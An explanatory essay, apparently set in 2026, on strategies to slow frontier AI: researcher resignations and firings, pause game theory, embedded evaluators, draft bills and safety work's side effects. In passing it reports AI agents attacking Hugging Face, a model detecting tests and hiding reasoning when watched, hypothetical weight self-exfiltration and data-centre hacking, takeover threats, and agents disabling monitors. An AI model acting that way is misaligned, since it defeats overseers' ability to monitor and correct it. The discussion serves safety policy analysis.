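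Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which had shaken him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found his departure more striking because Anthropic has made responsible development a core part of its identity. Others at the company were worried too. Fortune (2026) quoted a colleague named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

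Within days, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and OpenAI's Altman agreed. Coxon's resignation may have made it harder for the two executives to stay quiet, but Amodei had already signed the July statement, and METR's report had alarmed many people besides Coxon. Anthropic's six-week training delay came more than two months later, after protests and the departure of other researchers, so nobody can say how much Coxon's resignation contributed to it.

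Mills reported for Axios that by November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their best internal models were safe to release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests one reason why insiders see things differently from the public. A single research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens (the pieces of words in which companies measure AI use) in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what a customer could use in that time on the most generous consumer plan. Staff therefore see what models that nobody outside can buy can do with much more computing power. Their alarm is evidence about risk, though a few of them may also hope to impress investors.

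The employees bargaining for changes were badly divided over whether to withhold the strongest models, stop training new ones or keep looking for a technical solution. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic announced its training delay six days after the article appeared, but by then it had moved dozens of staff to safety work, so it had probably begun planning before the article. Months of argument inside the company are a more plausible cause of the delay than one news report.

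### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Employees who press for costly changes can also lose their jobs. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Before joining the company, they had helped start the paper in which researchers from several developers argued for keeping models' chains of thought open to monitoring.

That summer, staff at AI companies were discussing new models that could reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's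 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and several colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Greenblatt worked on the investigation under contract to METR and exchanged messages with Korbak on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

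On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

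OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. On 8 October, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies and separately explained what OpenAI had told them.

| | Reason the company gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI said later |
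|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| **Balesni** | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared | The same |
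| **Wang** | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking to The Information and said the article had damaged their work on an agreement between companies. They asked OpenAI to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, and to honour its promise to embed outside auditors. They also wrote that the abrupt firings were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

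OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They said they had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so. They agreed that the industry should commit to keeping models monitorable, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not describe the breach or publish evidence of it.

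Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he kept warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Scripps News reported that Balesni wrote that the company had punished all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Balesni was less certain after the Journal's investigation appeared. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation by paranoid, sleep-deprived people. Wiblin thought the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous.

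The known facts also fit a company investigating a real leak. A developer has good reason to protect the design of its best model, and an investigator who found self-deleting messages to a suspected leaker would understandably be suspicious. But many innocent people use that setting, which Korbak called a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. To decide between the two accounts, an outsider would need to see the rules on outside contacts that applied in August and anything OpenAI found that isn't in the letter.

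A similar dispute arose after OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi notes that Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign the letter supporting Altman, but cautions that this is only his side of the story. These two disputed cases give a cautious employee reason to keep quiet, whatever the company's motives were, but they don't establish a policy of retaliation.

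This exposes a difficulty in the negotiation Shlegeris describes. Staff bargain well because they know what is worth asking for, and safety staff often learn this by talking to outside experts. But those conversations are also what a company can most easily call a breach of confidence. Clear rules about what staff can share would help both sides. Anthropic has since told its employees they should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures.

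The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to exclude outsiders. OpenAI still went ahead with a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, although METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Their dismissal therefore did not block their first request, but no one can show that their letter secured it, since Altman had already promised it in September.

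### Staying or leaving

Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. If such a company has ten people willing to install safeguards, losing one removes a tenth of its capacity to install them, and the company may not hire a replacement. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to implement reasonable safety techniques that one more adds much less. Someone might still work there to produce research that other companies can use.

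He has talked to many people who left leading developers because they thought their employer was not cautious enough. In his experience, most found the company very unpleasant to work at and expected to do better research elsewhere. They weren't trying to protest, and most never criticised the company directly. Others dispute part of this. One commenter counted about six people who had publicly attacked OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, and another thought that the few who resigned in protest had not seen staying as a real option. If those who resigned were right about their prospects, following advice to stay would have kept them in jobs where they could achieve little.

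The argument for resigning publicly is that it informs outsiders. When safety researchers give cheerful interviews about their techniques and never mention that they would prefer the whole industry to stop, the public may conclude that experts have the danger under control. Critics of the companies argue that a researcher who isn't allowed to state that preference publicly gives her employer a good reputation it hasn't earned, and that she should leave and say why. She could probably do research of similar value elsewhere.

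The Google DeepMind researcher disagrees. He sees a large company as a collection of departments that barely coordinate, so a press office's caution is little evidence of whether the engineers training a model will accept a safer method. He mainly fears that outspoken employees will lead senior managers to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers, which would make it harder to influence the decisions that matter. He recommends arguing loudly on internal channels, where colleagues will see the arguments without journalists noticing.

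A former OpenAI employee who used to share this view has abandoned it. He recalls being vaguely afraid to speak in public while he worked there, but can now name almost nothing he should have feared. He suggests looking for actions that a company could punish only by being plainly unjust, so that even a dismissal would help the cause. The October firings show how hard that is. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information, not of speaking out, so outsiders still can't tell whether it treated them unjustly.

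Leaving can also change the industry in ways the person didn't intend. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around 2021 and founded Anthropic, which has since funded a lot of safety research but has also become one of the companies the others are racing. A researcher who resigns and joins a competitor may therefore slow one developer and speed up another.

No developer in these episodes delayed a model because a particular group of employees had threatened to resign. The concessions that clearly followed resignations, a new committee and an end to the non-disparagement terms, required little sacrifice. The large sacrifices of 2026 came after security incidents or after months of pressure from several sources at once. But Shlegeris's mechanism can work without a public threat, and successful private bargaining would leave little public evidence, so the public record probably understates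 what staff have won.

For someone at a company with few safety staff, this favours staying as long as she can still get safeguards installed or win colleagues over to a demand. If many others could do her job, she gives up less by leaving. Either way, she loses her bargaining power when she resigns, so she should make her demand first, with the support of as many capability researchers as she can find. The demand should be specific enough that everyone will know whether the company has agreed to it. If she expects to go public after a refusal, she should get written permission for her outside contacts well beforehand, because a dispute over confidentiality would distract from her reason for leaving.

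## What pressure from outside can achieve

An employee who resigns loses her bargaining power with the company, and most people outside the AI companies never had any. But outsiders can push for a rule that binds every developer at once, which employees can't get from a single employer. If its rivals have to wait too, a company that delays a model loses revenue but doesn't fall behind them, which removes most of the disadvantage of acting alone. An executive who refuses to slow down alone can therefore sincerely ask a government to slow everyone down.

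### When rivals would rather pause than race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to work out when two rivals would choose to pause. Most of them work at KU Leuven. Two are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The paper models states, not companies, and is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

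Each state chooses to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. The choice depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
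- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against the value of winning safely, so that a cost of 2 is twice as bad as a safe win is good;
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence.

Four outcomes are possible. In *Safe Harmony* both states pause, and in *Preemption* both race. In *Trust* each prefers to pause if the other does, but races if it expects the other to race. In *Subversion* the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

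Let *q* be the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. A state whose rival is pausing will also pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

A state whose rival is racing will still pause if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For two evenly matched states, q is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cost above which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
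|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The players move from racing to pausing if they come to see losing control as more harmful, if the prize for winning shrinks, or if they become less sure the prize exists.

A binding rule does the most good in the gap between the last two columns. With the figures in the first row, two states that put the cost at 5 could end up racing even though both would rather pause together. They need only a rule that each trusts the other to obey. If they put the cost at 1, both would still be better off pausing together, but each would gain by cheating, so the rule would need inspectors and penalties.

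Subversion is harder to deal with. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, with W and σ as in the first row. A leader that puts the cost above about 1.4 pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing unless it puts the cost above 3.6. If only the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent.

An opinion article in The New Indian Express applies the model to proposals to slow American AI while denying China advanced chips. It objects that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and that having fewer chips does not end it. This is correct in the model, where a weaker laggard is more inclined to race. But in the example, doubling the capability gap would also cut the racing laggard's chance of winning from 38 to about 8 per cent, making it much safer for the leader to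 pause.

Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would make pausing harder to sustain. They also treat the race as a single decision, although real competitors can watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by modelling two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the more capable firm moves further ahead of the state of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back, without any government telling them to, if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself, and even very fast progress in safety doesn't rule out the race.

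Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Campaigners who can't yet win a limit on AI development therefore have a reason to press for disclosure of what companies are running internally.

### Choosing what to demand

Outsiders who win a concession from a company often don't control what form it takes. As the model of the tradeoff between safety and usefulness showed, a company under pressure from a third party tends to do whatever satisfies that party with the least burden to itself. Redwood Research notes that campaigners for a law have to choose the safety measures in advance, partly based on what outsiders can check, and that companies may then lobby to change them. Private risk assessors are similarly constrained because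 they have to concentrate on concerns they can justify to their audience.

A good demand should therefore reduce risk, but it should also be easy to understand and check, have support from allies, and require no more of the company than the campaign can make it accept. Here is how three common demands compare.

| | Embedded outside evaluators | A safety case before each large training run | A cap on training compute |
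|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk reduction** | Indirect, since somebody has to act on the findings | Large if a regulator can reject a weak case | Large at first, then smaller as training methods improve |
| **Legibility** | Good; banks already have resident supervisors | Poor; few people can tell a strong case from a weak one | Good; the demand is a single number |
| **Verifiability** | Good if evaluators can say publicly what they were refused | Poor while tests are unreliable | Fairly good, because training needs huge data centres |
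| **Support** | Several leading companies, at least in principle | Anthropic supports something close to it | A public that wants slower AI, but not the US president |
| **Cost to the company** | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Anything from a little paperwork to an indefinite delay | High for any company at the limit |

The safety case looks best in theory because it delays a company only as long as the danger lasts. Rodriguez likes this feature of safety checkpoints, but doubts that anyone knows what evidence should count. She reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She also worries that checkpoints come too late, when a dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it. Asking for the case before training starts would help with that, but the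 company would then have no finished model to test and would have to argue from forecasts and its safeguards.

A company that wants to get through such a process without becoming safer probably can. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and works from a different one. He also can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game. This is the charge of safety theatre, and it applies most strongly to demands that a company can meet with a document.

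Compliance with a compute cap is harder to fake, but computing power is only one source of progress. Rodriguez compares the cap to limiting a car's fuel, which works until someone builds a more efficient engine. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power. Amodei would rather stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but he hasn't said where the thresholds should be.

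The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Someone has to be inside to tell the difference, so there is a case for demanding evaluators first. They reduce little risk by themselves, but without them it would be difficult to enforce a limit on capability or on how companies use AI to build AI.

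### What the laws cost so far

California's SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act regulate frontier developers. The state rules at issue in Congress cover public disclosure of risks, third-party audits and reports of critical incidents. To comply with rules like these, a company has to spend staff time and pay auditors, and a bad report may embarrass it, but the rules don't delay a training run.

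The penalties are small as well. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. A company with 40 billion dollars in annual revenue takes in 3 million about every 40 minutes. The law is useful mainly because it produces information that regulators, journalists and rival developers can use.

The European Union can impose much higher costs. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3 per cent is 1.2 billion dollars. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These threats could change a launch decision if companies expect the Commission to carry them out. But these powers mainly concern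 models on the European market, and a company's most dangerous model may be one that only its own staff use.

### Amodei's proposal and the evaluators

In September 2026, the head of a leading AI developer publicly asked for limits on the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was that he thought a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

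He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made that difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone.

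Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the evaluators. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. None of the three named a rate of progress he would accept, and supporting a general principle without a number commits them to very little. The New Indian Express points out that such endorsements require no sacrifice.

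Critics also asked whether the industry should set its own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but noted that Amodei's company was winning it. A leader gains if everyone slows down. The New Indian Express made a related argument about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. If every model above a certain capability needs a certificate, the companies that already have one keep their advantage.

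Regulatory capture doesn't explain everything. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to frontier companies, whereas incumbents usually prefer rules that burden small start-ups. The Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026, which would be unusual if the company had captured the government. Even a rule that benefits the leading company can reduce risk. When people suspect capture, it makes more sense to ask who sets the limit and whether a rival could meet it than to reject every proposal that a large company likes.

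The plan has progressed furthest on independent evaluators. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six members have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data and some details of model architecture, but they can tell the public what kind of material they removed and whether they agreed with the removal.

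UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has three levels of evaluator and that only METR has reached the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Before counting a company's evaluators, it therefore helps to check which of them can publish a finding the company dislikes.

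OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. One of them, METR, will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

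One weakness that remains even where access is good is that the companies choose their evaluators, whereas a bank's examiners work for the regulator. David Sacks has complained that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate, but it has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least 1 billion dollars in this kind of work over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic also concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

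The other weakness is that evaluators can publish a warning but can't stop a training run. Their reviews can still lead to changes, since OpenAI says it made repairs after the pilot review by METR and Redwood Research. But only a regulator with the power to act on such findings could force a reluctant company to make repairs.

### The White House accord and Anthropic's draft bill

The US government has so far chosen promises over such powers. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. President Trump had already refused to slow AI down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In the KU Leuven model, that amounts to setting the winner's advantage at 1, the value that leaves the least room for a pause. In China, the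 state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development.

The accord may have helped to get evaluators into OpenAI, which presented its November agreements as fulfilling its promises under the accord. But Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. A weak agreement can do harm if it gives a company an easier standard to meet than one it has already accepted.

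Anthropic wanted legislation too, and in October Politico published details of a draft federal bill that the company had been showing members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework behind it covers companies that train very large models and either earn more than 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend more than 1 billion on AI research.

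The dispute was mostly about when the government could stop a model. The draft required a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could act independently. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argues that this set the bar very high. No incident that the leading companies have reported came near that level of harm. After another Hugging Face attack, officials would have to convince a judge that the model was about to cause harm on that scale, even though it had done little damage so far.

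The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. Anthropic had lobbied against a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (2025). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes its position from June 2026 that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". So the question was whether the draft was strong enough to justify replacing the state rules.

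Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft was clearly unacceptable and accused the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "pretty reasonable", although it gave the government much weaker powers to make rules and to shut models down in an emergency than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before the House. The draft did give auditors better access to information than the rival bill.

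Bullock also saw a legitimate reason to limit emergency powers, which is that a president could use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic has good reason to worry about this, because the administration had already forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak. People who want a strong regulator also have to consider who will be in charge of it.

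In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft translated the company's published framework for a few congressional offices and left out ideas too new to write into law. He said that any override of state law should be narrow, but that the company had to address the issue because some members of Congress would not support a bill without an override. He promised to revise the wording to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz considered this an improvement but still unacceptable.

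By the end of November, Amodei was asking for much more. He wanted federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could add to, and he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases when the risk was unacceptable. Public criticism may have changed the company's position, or these proposals may have been the ideas that Cimino said were still too new for the draft. Either way, it was now harder for Anthropic to defend the October text as its preferred law.

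Some people think even the November version is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence altogether. Campaigning for a federal law could also leave developers with fewer obligations than before, if Congress overrides the state laws and provides little enforcement in return.

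### The comparison with cage-free eggs

Campaigners can also pressure companies directly rather than through governments, as animal advocates have done successfully. Over about a decade, they won around 3,000 new corporate policies on farm animal welfare, including promises from many of the largest food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. By one count, almost 1,000 companies had fulfilled their promises, or 88 per cent of those that had promised to finish by the end of the previous year. That count comes from a supporter of the campaigns and excludes promises that weren't yet due, but few voluntary pledges of any kind have as good a record.

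A former campaigner explains these victories by saying that a company gives in when it expects the campaign to cost it more than the concession. Suppose a restaurant chain spends 10 million dollars a year on eggs, and cage-free eggs cost 15 per cent more. The concession would cost 1.5 million a year, so a campaign that threatens 2 million in lost business should win. If an AI company with 40 billion dollars in revenue expects a six-week delay to cost it 5 per cent of a year's sales, a campaign for that delay would have to threaten losses of more than 2 billion.

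The chain also knows that its costs will never go much above 1.5 million, while an AI company may fear that a short delay will lose it the race for good. This is the strongest reason to doubt the comparison, but it applies mainly to demands that would burden a company heavily. Admitting an evaluator is a much smaller burden than a delay, so a campaign for it could succeed with the kind of pressure that worked on restaurants.

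The former campaigner later came to think that the race also makes companies more vulnerable to pressure. If losing a few weeks does a company so much harm, then anything that might distract managers or put off recruits for that long is a serious threat. Companies that sell many other products may also be easier targets. A boycott of everything Google sells would probably hurt more than a boycott of one chatbot, although Google can also afford to sit out a longer campaign.

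Egg campaigners also had the advantage of knowing exactly what to ask for. Food companies happily promise to care about animal welfare but are much more reluctant to accept a named standard they can be held to. When advocates wanted slower-growing breeds of chicken but didn't yet know which were best, they got companies to commit to whichever breeds a particular certifier would later approve.

AI has no certifier with that kind of authority, and Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see. Altman could therefore easily promise "employee-like access", and a breach would be hard to prove. Campaigners would do better to ask for a named evaluator with access to every large training run and the right to publish without permission, by a fixed date.

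## How each strategy helps or undermines the other

A campaign to give an evaluator access to every large training run depends on employees who will show the evaluator where to look. If the campaign turns managers against those employees, it may reduce safety overall. A cheap safety measure can also backfire if it reassures people who would otherwise have demanded more.

### Outside work that replaces a company's own

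According to an argument from September 2026, safety spending at an AI company tends to return to an equilibrium after a disturbance, because the company pays for as much safety as suits it commercially. When a charity supplies some of that safety for free, the company can spend less of its own money, and the total hardly changes. The author considers the company's savings a minor side effect because safety budgets are so small.

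In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warned governments and foundations that alignment work which mainly makes AI more useful might just replace work developers would otherwise do. They recommended supporting the work that most reduces large-scale risk relative to the usefulness it adds.

A charity's spending may replace only part of a company's own. If the company cuts its safety spending by 60 cents for every dollar the charity spends, the charity still adds 40 cents of safety work. The fraction replaced depends on the company. OpenAI greatly extended its monitoring at its own expense after the Hugging Face attack, so a charity that paid for a similar monitor there now would probably replace some of OpenAI's spending. Shlegeris's careless company buys almost no protection against misalignment, so a charity would have little to replace. The replacement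 argument is therefore weakest for the kind of company he had in mind when he recommended cheap measures.

Its author thinks safety staff at AI companies can do useful work, because people who care about preventing catastrophe can stop a company from chasing good scores on safety tests while its models learn to deceive. The author is more skeptical of projects that a company could plausibly complete by itself within a couple of months.

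One could test the argument by watching what companies do after outsiders release a good tool. Google DeepMind's safety team adopted Petri from Anthropic and then put more work into it, which is weak evidence against full replacement. But Petri may also have saved the team months of work, and outsiders don't know whether the team spent those months on safety.

### Incidents as warning signs

The same author describes another equilibrium, in how seriously companies, governments and the public take the risk. An incident alarms people, their alarm leads to more safety work, and that work prevents further incidents until the alarm fades. Outside safety work that prevents small incidents may only replace the effort those incidents would have prompted. It may also remove the warning signs that would have led to regulation or a treaty.

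The author would welcome more warning signs, including one larger than the Hugging Face incident. In the author's example, AI systems also copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) to outside computers and hack more data centres before people contain them.

This reasoning depends on how capable AI is, and the author distinguishes three phases. In the first, AI systems can't take over the world, so poor safety causes incidents that people survive and learn from. Good controls might keep an incident too small for outsiders to notice. In the second, a takeover is possible, and poor safety may result in a takeover instead of a warning. Good controls become very important, and the remaining warning signs are more likely to be incidents that a company catches internally. The third phase comes after a handoff.

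The argument is hard to act on because its author doesn't know when the second phase will begin and says it could be soon. Amodei estimates that agents might be able to take over the internet within months. A monitor takes time to build, test and install, so a researcher who waited for the second phase would probably have nothing ready when it began.

The argument also applies only to safeguards that prevent or limit incidents, but some safeguards reveal them. Anthropic learned of its oldest known incident only months afterwards, so the incident couldn't serve as a warning until then. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards can therefore increase the number of warning signs people see, while one that blocks actions may reduce it.

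Incidents also don't reliably produce rules. The Hugging Face attack led to pauses at OpenAI and helped persuade the industry's leaders to support slowing down, but by the end of November the US government had obtained only a voluntary accord. The author reports that a friend who lobbies in Germany finds that politicians are shocked when he explains the attack in detail. If so, warning signs have much less effect when nobody explains them, and explaining past incidents better may achieve more than allowing new ones.

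None of this is a good reason to withhold a safeguard that already exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contained incident would raise the chance of a good law by 5 percentage points, and that the law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 points. The incident would then reduce the risk by 0.2 points, or one chance in 500. If more than one in 500 such incidents escalated into the catastrophe, withholding the safeguard would increase the risk. Nobody can estimate the rate of escalation well enough to rely on it. The victims also count, and Hugging Face did not agree to serve as a warning. A safety team that had knowingly let such an attack happen would deserve to lose its colleagues' trust.

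The author concludes more mildly that work that only prevents warning signs is at worst slightly harmful. If outsiders don't do it, a small early incident may prompt companies to do it themselves, which would prevent the larger warning sign anyway. This is a reason to fund other work, such as ambitious alignment research or ways to verify a treaty, neither of which makes incidents much rarer or less visible. The argument would be much weaker if governments kept failing to act after serious incidents, or if companies with better safeguards disclosed more.

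### The dangerous valley

A safety measure can also do harm by making a dangerous product easier to sell. Guest and colleagues use the term *dangerous valley* for the range in which an AI system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it, but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. The valley exists because people other than the developer would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.

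Suppose, again with invented figures, that deploying a model would bring 10 units of benefit to its developer and 50 to society, while a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to the developer and 5,000 to society. The developer then gains from deployment if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 1 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Does the developer deploy? | Expected effect on society |
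|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | 0 |
| 8% | Yes | −350 |
| 3% | Yes | −100 |
| 0.5% | Yes | +25 |

A safeguard that lowers the chance from 15 to 8 per cent makes society much worse off, because the developer then deploys a model it would otherwise have held back. A safeguard that lowers it from 8 to 3 per cent saves society 250 units, because the developer would have deployed anyway, though the model still shouldn't be in use. The valley is therefore a reason to reject a safeguard only if the developer would have held the model back without it.

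That condition often fails. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its testers' doubts, so a further safeguard would not have been what persuaded the company to release it. Nor would a further safeguard be what persuades a company to run a model it already runs internally. GPT-6.1 Astra is more likely to meet the condition, because OpenAI held it back. OpenAI's improvements led into the valley if they left that model's successor with a risk that only the company would find acceptable, but led across it if they removed nearly all the risk.

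Guest and colleagues call safety work extremely valuable and don't recommend withholding it. They would rather make the developer's threshold match society's, for example through a licensing system that lets regulators block deployments that are too risky. They also recommend strong security around model weights, so that a reckless group can't steal and deploy an unsafe model.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have given the government much less power to stop a model than a licensing system would. Wiblin explains that an order halting a model would have expired after 45 days, and that the government would have had to prove its whole case again to renew it. Under a licensing system, the developer has to make its case before it deploys anything. A researcher who worries about the valley therefore has a reason to support costly rules alongside her technical work.

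Guest and colleagues also warn of a false sense of security, in which safety work convinces people that the risk is low and they neglect other precautions. This can happen even if the safeguard doesn't change any decision to deploy. Researchers can reduce the danger by saying plainly whether a method will still work on more capable systems. Someone who has built a good monitor for present agents could add that an agent that is better at hacking might disable it. She would lose only some publicity by saying so.

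### What pressure can cost the people inside

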